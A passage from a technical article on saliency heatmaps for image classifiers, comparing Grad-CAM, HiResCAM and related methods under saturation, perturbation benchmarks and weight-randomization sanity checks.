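They give a more troubling example with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a pixel-level method that distributes the score backwards through the network according to fixed rules. They inserted a layer before the head with two additional units that add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The next layer cancels the two, so every output stays the same. But under a common LRP rule that follows only positive contributions, nearly all the credit moved to the disconnected photographs.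 HiResCAM's map at the same feature maps would not change, because its gradients depend only on the function the head computes, not on how the head's layers are arranged.

In the segmentation study from the previous section, Hasany and colleagues used RISE, the method based on random masks, as an independent check on their heatmaps. In DiFull, RISE located the connected photograph well in about half the grids and produced noisy maps in the rest. When a mask leaves part of the connected photograph visible, RISE also assigns importance to anything else the mask leaves visible. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks and found similar results in some trials with 6,000, so the 2,000 masks in the segmentation study were probably too few to prevent this. Agreement with RISE is still evidence, but RISE can itself highlight places that the network could not use.

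Occlusion, which slides a small cover over the picture and records how the score changes, did much better. Covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives that photograph no credit. Occlusion is therefore the better independent check for a network like this one, although its result still depends on the size of the cover.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary networks

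All three groups had to alter standard networks so that different positions would have different effects on the score. On an unaltered ResNet or DenseNet, a Grad-CAM heatmap taken directly before the pooling equals the HiResCAM one, and the rate of these errors is zero. The distances of 0.6 to 3.0 that Draelos and Carin measured therefore don't apply to the ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that most people use, despite the shared names.

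Their altered networks may also overstate how severe the problem is in other networks with linear heads. With a 6 by 6 grid and 512 channels, the last layer has 18,432 weights for each class. Draelos and Carin started these weights at random values and trained them on only 7,087 images, so neighbouring positions probably ended up with quite different weights for the same feature, partly by chance. Grad-CAM averages these weights and loses more information the more they vary. With more training data, they might vary less. HiResCAM would be exact in both cases, because the network uses these weights even where they differ by chance.

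VGG-16 is the ordinary classifier for which the results matter most, because its standard head treats positions differently. The masked version shows that false highlights can survive training on more than a million photographs, whereas the theorem covers only random networks. But an unmasked VGG-16 can use every region of the picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues followed the common practice of training with random crops and mirror images, which encourages a head to respond to an animal in much the same way wherever it appears. The masked head could not do this for the lower rows. The gradients of an ordinary VGG-16 therefore probably vary less between distant parts of the picture than those of the masked network.

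They still vary a lot between neighbouring cells because of the max pooling after the last convolution. If the layers after the pooling treated all positions alike, the errors would stay within two-by-two blocks of cells, and interpolation would blur most of them away. A VGG-16 heatmap can therefore highlight roughly the right places even when $r_k$ is large. None of these experiments measured how often the heatmaps highlight clearly wrong places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained an unmasked network but scored heatmaps only for the masked one. Rao and colleagues ran VGG networks in the ordinary Grid Pointing Game, where a highlight on the wrong photograph may correctly show what the network used.

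Among the three studies, only Draelos and Carin used unedited photographs and networks whose output could depend on the whole picture, so theirs comes closest to normal use. But they report average distances, which don't show whether most maps are slightly wrong or a few are badly wrong. Measuring how often maps mislead would require defining a misleading map, such as one whose brightest cell did not raise the score, and counting such maps over many pictures. This would be easy with a linear head, because each cell's contribution to the score is known for every picture.

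The disconnected grids may be the closest of the experiments to one common use of Grad-CAM, explaining object detectors, even though they look the most artificial. An object detector gives each box its own score, which depends mainly on the features in and around that box, and photographs of streets or herds contain many objects of the same class. Similarly, in DiPart each head depends mostly on one photograph, and a second copy of the class lies outside its reach. Yamauchi's comparison on a standard detector agrees with this, since Grad-CAM put far less of its heat inside the correct box than the methods whose weights vary by position.

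## What HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover

HiResCAM's guarantee relates the cells of the last feature maps to a raw class score, and it applies only to models with a linear head. People often use the method on models with deeper heads, or interpret the heatmap as if it described individual pixels.

### Deeper heads and saturation

With a linear head, an activation's gradient is the same whatever the activation's value, so multiplying the two gives exactly what the activation added to the score. In a deeper head, the gradient only describes how the score responds to small changes around the current activations. Multiplying it by the activation is accurate only if the score keeps changing at that rate all the way down to an activation of zero, which it may not.

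A head with one activation $x$ and the score $s = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows how badly this can go.

| Activation $x$ | Score | Gradient | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the whole score depends on this activation, since without it the score would be 0. But the gradient there is zero, so both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM leave the cell dark. This is known as saturation.

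A head can easily learn such a function. The inner ReLU lowers the score when a feature is missing. Once the feature is strong enough, the ReLU turns off and passes no gradient. MobileNetV2 has the same shape built in, because its activation function stops rising at 6. If a program takes the feature maps from before that function, the gradient is zero wherever a feature exceeds 6.

Eshghi and colleagues list saturation among the general weaknesses of gradient-based heatmaps. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, object that Grad-CAM's successors still use plain gradients and so have the same problem. One repair is to average the gradient over a range of activation values. If the gradient is 1 for activations between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2, its mean over the whole range is 0.5. Multiplying that mean by the change in activation, 2, recovers the full effect of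 1. But the result depends on the starting point, because the mean gradient between 1 and 2 is still 0. *Not All CAMs Are Complete* treats two existing variants, Integrated Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-CAM, as special cases of one general scheme for perturbing the input.

Saturation also makes HiResCAM miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a picture shows two cats, each cat gives one cell an activation of 1, and the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Both gradients are zero, so HiResCAM highlights neither cat. The right attribution isn't obvious, because removing one cat leaves the score at 1 but removing both lowers it to 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages what each cell adds to the score over every order of adding the cells. It gives each cat 0.5.

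*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows that a cell's HiResCAM value equals its Shapley value if we replace the head with its linear approximation at the current activations, because the cell then adds the same amount in every order. Cai also derives a second-order version that corrects for curvature. This correction would not help in the two-cats example, because a head made of linear layers and ReLUs has no curvature within its flat pieces. On such networks, the correction can only come from the softmax term that Cai adds to the class score. The second-order version raised HiResCAM's overall score on VGG-16 from 78.39 to 78.49 out of 100.

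Averaging can improve the map when the head is saturated. Suppose one channel has activations of 2 and 0.5 in two cells, and the score is the sum of the table's function over both cells, which is 1.5. Removing the first cell would lower the score by 1, and removing the second would lower it by 0.5. The gradients are 0 and 1, so HiResCAM gives the more important first cell 0 and the second 0.5. Grad-CAM uses the mean gradient of 0.5, which gives the cells 1 and 0.25 and ranks them correctly. Draelos and Carin's case against averaging is therefore secure only when the head is linear or close to it.

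Cai tested both methods on Swin Transformers, a family of image transformers that end in average pooling, using maps from the start of the last transformer block. At that layer, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM beat a control that gave each channel a random weight, and only two other methods did. Cai suspects that simple approximations cannot capture the effect of the attention layers between that point and the output.

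Explaining a class's probability instead of its raw score also makes the head non-linear, because it adds the softmax. Cai proves that, for both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, the resulting map is a weighted sum of the differences between this class's map and the other classes' maps. With two classes, the map is $p_1 p_2 (H_1 - H_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classes' probabilities and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their signed maps. In the earlier two-class example, this gives 0.21 at the bottom-right cell, which determined the predicted class, and zero elsewhere. But the factor $p_1 p_2$ approaches zero as either probability approaches 1. ResNet-18 gave one photograph of an axolotl a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the Grad-CAM map for that probability failed to highlight the animal.

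### A cell is not a patch of pixels

Even with a linear head, HiResCAM's values are exact for cells of the feature map, not for pixels. The heatmap places each cell's value over a small patch of the picture, but the cell's receptive field is much larger. In VGG-16, the filter sizes add up to a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels at the last convolutional layer, for a picture of 224 by 224. A cell near the middle can depend on 77% of the picture, but the heatmap shows its value over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5%. In a ResNet-18, the receptive field is 435 pixels wide, about twice the width of the picture.

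Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. These networks do preserve the order of the cells, since a cell further left is centred on pixels further left. But the order doesn't show how far from a cell's centre the evidence was. If a correct map highlights the tracks under a train, the cells there may have responded to the wheels just above.

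Pixels near the centre of a receptive field tend to count more than those at its edges, which makes the problem less severe than the receptive field sizes suggest. If two filters in a row each average three neighbouring values, the result depends on five inputs with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, because more paths lead from the middle than from the edges. This is only a tendency, because filters in a trained network don't weight their inputs equally.

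In the masked VGG, the head ignores the lower 9 of 14 rows of cells. The lowest row it uses corresponds to pixel rows 65 to 80, but that row's receptive field reaches down to pixel row 170. Only the 54 pixel rows below that, 24% of the picture, cannot affect the score. HiResCAM's enlarged map is zero from row 89 to the bottom, which is 61% of the picture. Pixels in the 82 rows from 89 to 170, more than a third of the picture, could therefore affect the score but got no highlight.

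Taimeskhanov and colleagues count the dark band against HiResCAM. The map shows contributions correctly, but the band is an omission for someone who wants to know which pixels mattered. How serious the omission is depends on how much the pixels in the band affected the score, which the experiment didn't measure.

Another approach carries the explanation back through the convolutional layers instead of stretching a coarse grid. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) does this and reports a deletion score of 0.164 on bird photographs, compared with 0.409 for the best competing method (lower is better). On pet photographs, the scores were 0.384 and 0.571. Finer detail probably accounts for some of the gain, but the method also weights the channels differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the coarse grid.

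### What the finished heatmap leaves out

Very different images can produce the same heatmap because the ReLU removes evidence against the class and the rescaling removes information about the strength of the evidence. Suppose the four cells of a network contribute 0.2, −4, −6 and −3 to the score for "boat". The score is −12.8, which is strong evidence against a boat. The ReLU sets the three negative values to zero, the rescaling turns 0.2 into 1, and the heatmap shows one cell at full brightness. An image with contributions of 8, 0, 0 and 0 produces the same heatmap.

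Cai says the map before the ReLU is a better explanation than the map after it, because some regions count against the class. Showing this map requires two colours, one for positive values and one for negative. Comparing maps across images also requires a fixed colour scale and the class score printed beside each map. HiResCAM already computes the signed values, so none of this requires a new method.

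### Grad-CAM often wins perturbation tests

In the two benchmarks described here, HiResCAM mostly does worse than Grad-CAM when researchers remove the highlighted parts of a picture and see how the prediction changes. We might expect it to do better if it is the more faithful method.

Poolpol and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on their breast-MRI classifier, using 116 test scans. They ran a deletion test and an insertion test, which started from an empty image. In the classifier, one transformer processes each slice of the scan and a second combines the slices. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply to a transformer head like this one. The paper doesn't name the layer used for the heatmaps, but attention lets gradients differ from patch to patch, so the two methods could produce different maps.

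| Test | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, patches blocked inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |
| Deletion, patches set to the scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Deletion, patches painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Deletion, patches painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Insertion, patches blocked inside the network | 0.505 | 0.637 | 0.583 |

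Grad-CAM scored better in all five comparisons (lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion). With patches blocked inside the network, the 95% intervals for deletion do not overlap (0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM, 0.390 to 0.444 for HiResCAM), while those for insertion overlap slightly.

The order reversed when Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over the three diagnoses and used the absolute values of the gradients. HiResCAM then did better than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.421 to 0.475, where lower is better) and insertion (0.568 to 0.528). These averaged maps no longer explain one diagnosis, so they matter less here, but they suggest that Grad-CAM's advantage came from how it separates the classes. The study covers a single task, and its classifier was right in only 57% of cases.

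Cai's benchmark is much larger, covering all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12 networks. For the 11 networks with average pooling, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical directly before the pooling, so Cai reports them there as one method. They can differ on VGG-16, and on the other 11 if the maps come from the last convolution, before the normalization and the ReLU.

The average drop in Cai's tests is the percentage of confidence the network loses when the picture is multiplied by the heatmap, which blacks out the regions where the heatmap is dark. The drop in deletion is the loss from blacking out the bright regions instead. Each cell below lists HiResCAM first and Grad-CAM second.

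| Network and layer | Average drop (lower is better) | Drop in deletion (higher is better) | Brightness of the map | Composite score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last ReLU | 25.07 / 22.67 | 35.66 / 38.68 | 27.90 / 30.06 | 78.39 / 78.14 |
| ResNet-18, last convolution | 21.47 / 20.03 | 49.39 / 51.07 | 37.04 / 38.36 | 77.12 / 76.94 |
| ResNet-50, last convolution | 18.00 / 16.91 | 37.35 / 38.37 | 35.21 / 36.36 | 78.74 / 78.53 |
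| ResNet-101, last convolution | 15.45 / 14.59 | 36.89 / 37.56 | 37.78 / 38.97 | 78.14 / 77.78 |
| ResNet-152, last convolution | 15.02 / 14.11 | 35.01 / 35.99 | 37.78 / 38.86 | 78.31 / 78.03 |
| ResNeXt-50, last convolution | 14.60 / 13.69 | 36.66 / 37.93 | 40.03 / 40.75 | 77.33 / 77.21 |
| MobileNetV2, last convolution | 15.90 / 16.97 | 55.59 / 51.55 | 44.19 / 42.15 | 74.85 / 75.83 |

Grad-CAM did better on both confidence tests for six of the seven networks, usually by one or two points. The exception is MobileNetV2.

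### What the perturbation tests reward

Brightness is another possible explanation for Cai's results. On every network in the table, the method with the brighter map scored better on both confidence tests, including on MobileNetV2, where HiResCAM's map was brighter. A brighter map leaves more of the picture visible in the first test and blacks out more of it in the second, which gives it an advantage in both regardless of which regions it highlights. The composite score, which penalizes brightness, ranks the two methods in the opposite order on all seven networks.

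Cai acknowledges the weakness and cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives every pixel but one nearly the same weight and still gets an almost perfect average drop. Workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger than HiResCAM's for most classes, so this bias toward large highlights probably favours Grad-CAM in many comparisons.

Deletion and insertion tests that remove patches in order are less open to this, because they use only the ranking. But a map with many zeros leaves most of the picture unranked, because the ReLU sets every cell with a net negative contribution to zero. The test then removes those cells in an arbitrary order, while a broad map still ranks them. In the breast-MRI study, HiResCAM came closer to Grad-CAM when only the first 30% of patches counted. Its improvement over a random order was about 70% of Grad-CAM's on deletion, compared with 54% over the full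 run, and about 85% on insertion, compared with 59%. Ties among the low-ranked patches could explain part of that, though the study doesn't test for it.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. Grad-CAM scored better on deletion (0.081 vs. 0.110) and insertion (0.888 vs. 0.774). The paper attributes the gap to the sparseness of the Grad-CAM++ maps, but still concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful. If sparseness explains the gap, the scores are weaker evidence of which pixels the network relied on.

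The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In the breast-MRI study, black and white patches had intensities outside the range of any test scan, so the classifier was processing images unlike any it was trained on. With black patches, all six methods scored within 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random.

Deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Poly-CAM* found that pixel-level gradient methods generally did better than other methods on deletion but worst on insertion, and it attributes this to their noisy maps. Removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole picture, so the model's confidence falls quickly, but restoring scattered pixels doesn't bring back a recognizable object. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports no consistent faithfulness among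 CAM methods across architectures and settings.

If the head is linear, no method can beat HiResCAM on a perturbation test that sets cells of the feature maps to zero, highest-ranked first, and measures how far the score falls. The signed HiResCAM map ranks cells by their contributions to the score, so no other order can lower the score further in the same number of steps. In the four-cell example with contributions of 8, 0, 0 and −3, the score goes from 5 to −3, −3, −3 and finally 0. In Grad-CAM's order, it goes from 5 to −3, 0, 0 and 0. This restates the proof, so it isn't independent evidence. But it shows that where HiResCAM does worse in the benchmarks, the cause must be something the proof leaves out, such as a deeper head, pixels in place of cells, probabilities in place of scores, or ties after the ReLU.

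Neither benchmark included the most direct test of Draelos and Carin's advice, which would compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer and no pooling before it. Draelos and Carin's altered ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 meet that requirement, and HiResCAM's map is exact for the cells of both networks. If Grad-CAM still scored higher when parts of the image were covered, a non-linear head could not be the reason. The next things to examine would be the step from cells to pixels and the test itself.

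## What happens to Grad-CAM and pixel-level heatmaps when the weights are randomized

Unlike perturbation tests, which change the image, randomization tests keep the image the same and replace the network's weights with random numbers. Those weights hold everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that shows how the network reached its answer should change. If it stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

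Adebayo and colleagues introduced these tests in 2018 and applied them to Grad-CAM and several pixel-level methods. Draelos and Carin give the usual summary, which is that Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed, while Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Gradient × Input still produced convincing maps for networks that had learned nothing useful. This is roughly right, but whether some methods pass depends on how one measures the similarity of two maps.

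### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test compares the heatmaps for one picture and one class before and after randomization. In the cascading version, the experimenters randomize the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and then each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remain. In the single-layer version, they randomize one layer and keep the others as trained, to see which layers the heatmap depends on.

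Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five guesses include the correct class for 93.9% of test images. They randomized it one block at a time, in 17 stages, replacing the filter weights, biases and batch normalization values with draws from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results. They also tested two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with none, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing).

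The second test used new networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pictures with shuffled labels. By memorizing the labels, these networks matched them on more than 95% of the training pictures, but they did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces similar maps for such a network and a properly trained one, its maps do not depend on the real relationship between pictures and labels.

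Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations over pixels, one using the signed values and one ignoring the signs. The third compared the directions of edges in the two maps. The fourth was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, write the score for one window of maps $A$ and $B$ as a product of two factors. The first compares the average brightness of the two windows, and the second compares their patterns:

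$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + C_2}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + C_2}.$$

The covariance and variances are computed over the pixels in the window, and the small constant $C_2$ prevents division by zero. Two identical maps score 1.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise to find out what unrelated maps would score. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

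### How each method fared

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over many copies of the picture with added noise | Changes |
| Gradient × Input | Each pixel's value times its gradient | Keeps the picture's outline, but the signed ranking collapses |
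| Integrated Gradients | Each pixel's difference from a baseline picture, times its average gradient on the way from the baseline to the picture | Keeps the picture's outline, but the signed ranking collapses |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative signals set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Guided Backpropagation map times the enlarged Grad-CAM map | Barely changes |
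| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by their mean gradients | Changes |

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then randomized every weight in the network and made the map again. The two maps were nearly indistinguishable. Both showed the bones in sharp detail, and a doctor could easily have taken either one as a sign that the network was using the right structures.

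Guided Grad-CAM barely changes when the weights are randomized, even though Grad-CAM, one of its two factors, does change. The fine detail comes from the other factor, guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM only brightens or darkens broad areas of that detail, so the edges within any area that stays bright look the same as before.

### Why multiplying by the image keeps its outline

Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the input image, which stays the same when the network's weights are randomized. Wherever a pixel's value is zero, the map is zero for any network.

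For example, take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the trained network's gradients at the last two are 3 and −2. Multiplying values by gradients gives the map 0, 0, 3 and −2. Suppose randomization changes the sizes of those two gradients to 2 and 3 and makes each positive or negative with equal chance. If we ignore signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps is 0.78 whatever the new signs are, because the two zero pixels rank last in both maps. With signs, it is equally likely to be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so it averages zero. The new map keeps the shape of the picture but no longer shows which pixels counted for or against the class.

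Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a picture by two unrelated random patterns. The two products look much alike because a viewer recognizes the picture in both, as Gupta and Arora (2019) explain in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Gupta and Arora also show a trained network's Gradient × Input maps for a handwritten 3. The 3 is clearly visible in the map for each class they display, including 5 and 7.

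Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Its value for pixel $p$ is

$$(x_p - \bar{x}_p) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_p} \, dt,$$

where $x$ is the picture and $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, usually a black image. The integral averages the gradient and depends on the weights. The factor in front doesn't, and with a black baseline it is simply the picture.

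Edges can appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active positions. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring positions are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows in the map. This happens even with a random filter. In deep networks, however, the plain gradient looks more like noise, and the noise changes with the weights.

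### Why Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the picture

Guided Backpropagation never uses the pixel values directly, so it needs another explanation. Draelos and Carin cite theoretical work showing that the method partly reconstructs the image because of how it handles ReLUs and max pooling. A small example with only ReLUs shows how this happens.

If a patch has two pixels with values 3 and 1, and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are applied to it, only the first two filters have positive outputs, so only they pass a signal back through their ReLUs. If the layers above are random and send each of these two filters a signal of +1 or −1 with equal chance, the plain gradient is the sum of the two filters' weights, each multiplied by its signal. The gradient can be (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) or (−2, 0), and its average is zero at both pixels.

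Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals. The four cases then give (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and their average is (1, 0), so the brighter pixel gets the higher value. If the pixels are 1 and 3 instead, the first and third filters are active and the average becomes (0, 1), so the higher value moves to the second pixel, which is now the brighter one.

The active filters are the ones that match the patch, so keeping only positive signals adds matching filters together, and their sum resembles the patch. With ordinary gradients, about half of the filters would be subtracted, which cancels the resemblance on average. A real network has many filters and overlapping patches, so much of this averaging happens within a single map. The resemblance comes from discarding negative signals and doesn't require trained weights. For the same reason, the maps for different classes tend to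 look alike.

### Why new head weights change Grad-CAM

Inception v3 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's weight for each channel is that layer's class weight, up to a constant factor. The first stage of the cascade replaces these weights and leaves the feature maps unchanged.

Randomizing the class weights can change which cells are bright, as in the invented two-channel network used earlier to explain CAM. Its first channel is active only in the top-left cell, and its second only in the top-right and bottom-left cells. With class weights of 3 and −1, only the top-left cell is bright in the finished heatmap. If the random weights are −1 and 2, that cell goes dark and the top-right and bottom-left cells reach full brightness.

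A random head doesn't always have this effect. With weights of 0.5 and −2, the finished map is the same as the original, because the ReLU removes the negative values and rescaling removes the difference in size. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, one random head in four reproduces the original map, and one in four has two negative weights and leaves the map blank. With hundreds of channels, an exact match is very unlikely but a partial match isn't, so the test is worth repeating with several sets of random weights.

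At this first stage the map can still highlight real objects, because the trained convolutional layers still detect them, but it no longer distinguishes what matters for a particular class. *Poly-CAM* reports that the maps from its own CAM-type methods on VGG-16 stopped being class-specific soon after the first classifier layer was randomized, then lost more and more features as the randomization moved down through the convolutional layers.

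Cells with large activations are also brighter on average when the head is random. As in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' random network, the ReLU leaves each cell with a positive value on average, and this value grows with the size of the cell's activations. The cells with large activations are often the ones that were bright in the original map. We should therefore expect randomizing the head to reduce Grad-CAM's similarity to the original map, but not necessarily to zero.

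### The SSIM result for Grad-CAM

In the caption for their 2018 SSIM results on Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues place both Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation among the methods whose maps changed least. This result gets less attention than their others, and it is hard to reconcile with the verdict that Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed.

SSIM itself may be part of the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide on pictures 299 pixels wide. Inception v3's last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide in the enlarged heatmap, and a Grad-CAM map is almost flat within one window.

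For example, if neighbouring cells differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the brightness changes by about 0.008 per pixel, and the variance within a window is about 0.00013. The usual value of $C_2$ for this scale is 0.0009, much larger than that variance. If one map gets brighter from left to right and the other from top to bottom, their covariance is zero, but the second factor of SSIM is still about 0.77. Even if the two maps slope in opposite directions, the factor is about 0.55. Where both maps are black, SSIM is exactly 1.

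For two unrelated noisy maps that each have a variance of 0.04 within the window, the second factor is about 0.01. SSIM can therefore give a score near zero to two noisy maps and a high score to two smooth heatmaps that highlight different objects. We calculated these figures ourselves for enlarged maps, so they show only that SSIM could have produced the result.

For Grad-CAM, comparing the 8 by 8 maps before enlargement would be more informative. One could compute a rank correlation over the 64 signed values or check whether the brightest cell has moved.

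### Later repetitions

Binder and colleagues repeated the cascading test on three other networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), averaging the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps again changed less than those from the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, so the method's failure isn't specific to Inception v3. They didn't report results for Grad-CAM, so its SSIM result remains unresolved.

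Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also tested the role of the image multiplier directly in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $(x_p - \bar{x}_p)$, using ten sets of random weights at each stage. Without the factor, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high. The maps also looked random from the third layer onwards, whereas the picture remained recognizable when the factor was included. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to almost zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized, and stayed there for the rest of the cascade.

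Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on text, using a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients changed after randomization even with the multiplier, and the median similarity was close to zero. The model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the method sums the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in this sum. The multiplier therefore preserves the most similarity when each value in the map comes from very few inputs, as in an image, where each pixel has only three colour values.

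Gupta and Arora confirmed on VGG-19 that Gradient × Input maps keep much of their appearance when the weights are randomized. Their remedy computes a map for every class, then keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if it is the highest of any class at that pixel, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. In a network with random gradients, every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score, so with 1,000 classes the chosen class should keep only one or two pixels in a thousand. The maps did become almost blank when any layer was random, while the trained network's maps remained comparable in quality to ordinary Gradient × Input maps.

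Grad-CAM has done well on randomization tests in medical imaging. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia and found Grad-CAM the most sensitive to both random weights and random labels. A related study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), used the cascading test on Inception v3 with eight methods, including Grad-CAM, and took an SSIM of 0.5 as its baseline. That baseline is lenient compared with the near-zero SSIM that Adebayo and colleagues found for noise, although smooth maps could exceed even 0.5 by the calculation above.

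### HiResCAM under randomization

Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids the problem that made Gradient × Input fail, because it doesn't multiply anything by the raw image. They did not run a randomization test.

The argument holds for the later stages of the cascade, because HiResCAM multiplies gradients by activations, and the activations change once the randomization reaches the convolutional layers. But while only the head is random, the activations still come from trained layers, and they play the same role as the input image in Gradient × Input. If every channel is zero at some cell, the HiResCAM heatmap is zero there whatever the head's weights are. The trained feature maps can therefore leave a coarse outline in the heatmap.

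HiResCAM has some protection because it sums hundreds of channels at each cell. With a random head, many of the positive and negative terms cancel, much as they do in the word scores for text. Strongly active cells still have an advantage after the ReLU.

For Inception v3, we can infer HiResCAM's results from Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the network's last convolutional unit. If they meant the output of the last block, average pooling follows directly, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical there. This is true whatever the weights are, so it holds at all 17 stages of the cascade. HiResCAM would then have the same scores as Grad-CAM on every measure, including SSIM. We can't make the same inference for the small convolutional network, because it flattens its feature maps and passes them to a layer of 1,024 units.

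When a network flattens its feature maps into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM should change more than Grad-CAM at the first stage. Each position gets its own random weights, so HiResCAM's values at different cells are independent. If two cells have the same activations in every channel, Grad-CAM always gives them the same value, whatever the random weights are, while HiResCAM gives them opposite signs half the time, so that only one appears in the finished map. HiResCAM's map would therefore break up into scattered cells, while Grad-CAM's would keep more of the shape of the feature maps.

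*There and Back Again* (2020), a study of gradient-based heatmaps, ran the only direct test of HiResCAM's formula. It predates HiResCAM and calls the formula linear approximation. The test randomized the weights of VGG-16 in a cascade of eight stages, from the last fully connected layer to the first convolution, and used three of Adebayo and colleagues' pictures (a junco, an ear of corn and an Irish terrier). The maps gradually lost their focus on the object as more layers became random, which the study counts as the desired sensitivity to the weights.

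This supports Draelos and Carin's claim better than their own argument does, because HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ on VGG-16. However, the evidence is three pictures judged by eye, with no similarity scores and no Grad-CAM maps for comparison. Draelos and Carin's altered ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 would suit a larger test, since HiResCAM's map is exact for both, even with random weights.

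## What passing a randomization test shows

Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 shows that its heatmaps are sensitive to the model's weights, but not that they are faithful. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a method useful for debugging a model "ought to be sensitive to model parameters". A method can meet that requirement and still assign importance to the wrong places.

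Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes when the weights change, so the gradient passes the test. A broken method that swaps the two numbers and returns $(w_2, w_1)$ changes just as much, so it also passes, even though it is wrong whenever the two weights differ.

Suppose a program turns every heatmap upside down. It flips both the original map and the one from the randomized model, so their rank correlation and SSIM stay the same, and neither score distinguishes the correct method from the flipped one.

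### Wrong before and after

Grad-CAM can pass the test in the same way despite its averaging error. Suppose a feature map has two cells and the head is connected only to the upper one, much as in the masked VGG-16. The first of two channels has an activation of 2 in the upper cell and 1 in the lower cell, and the second has 1 in the upper and 2 in the lower. The table lists the upper cell's value first.

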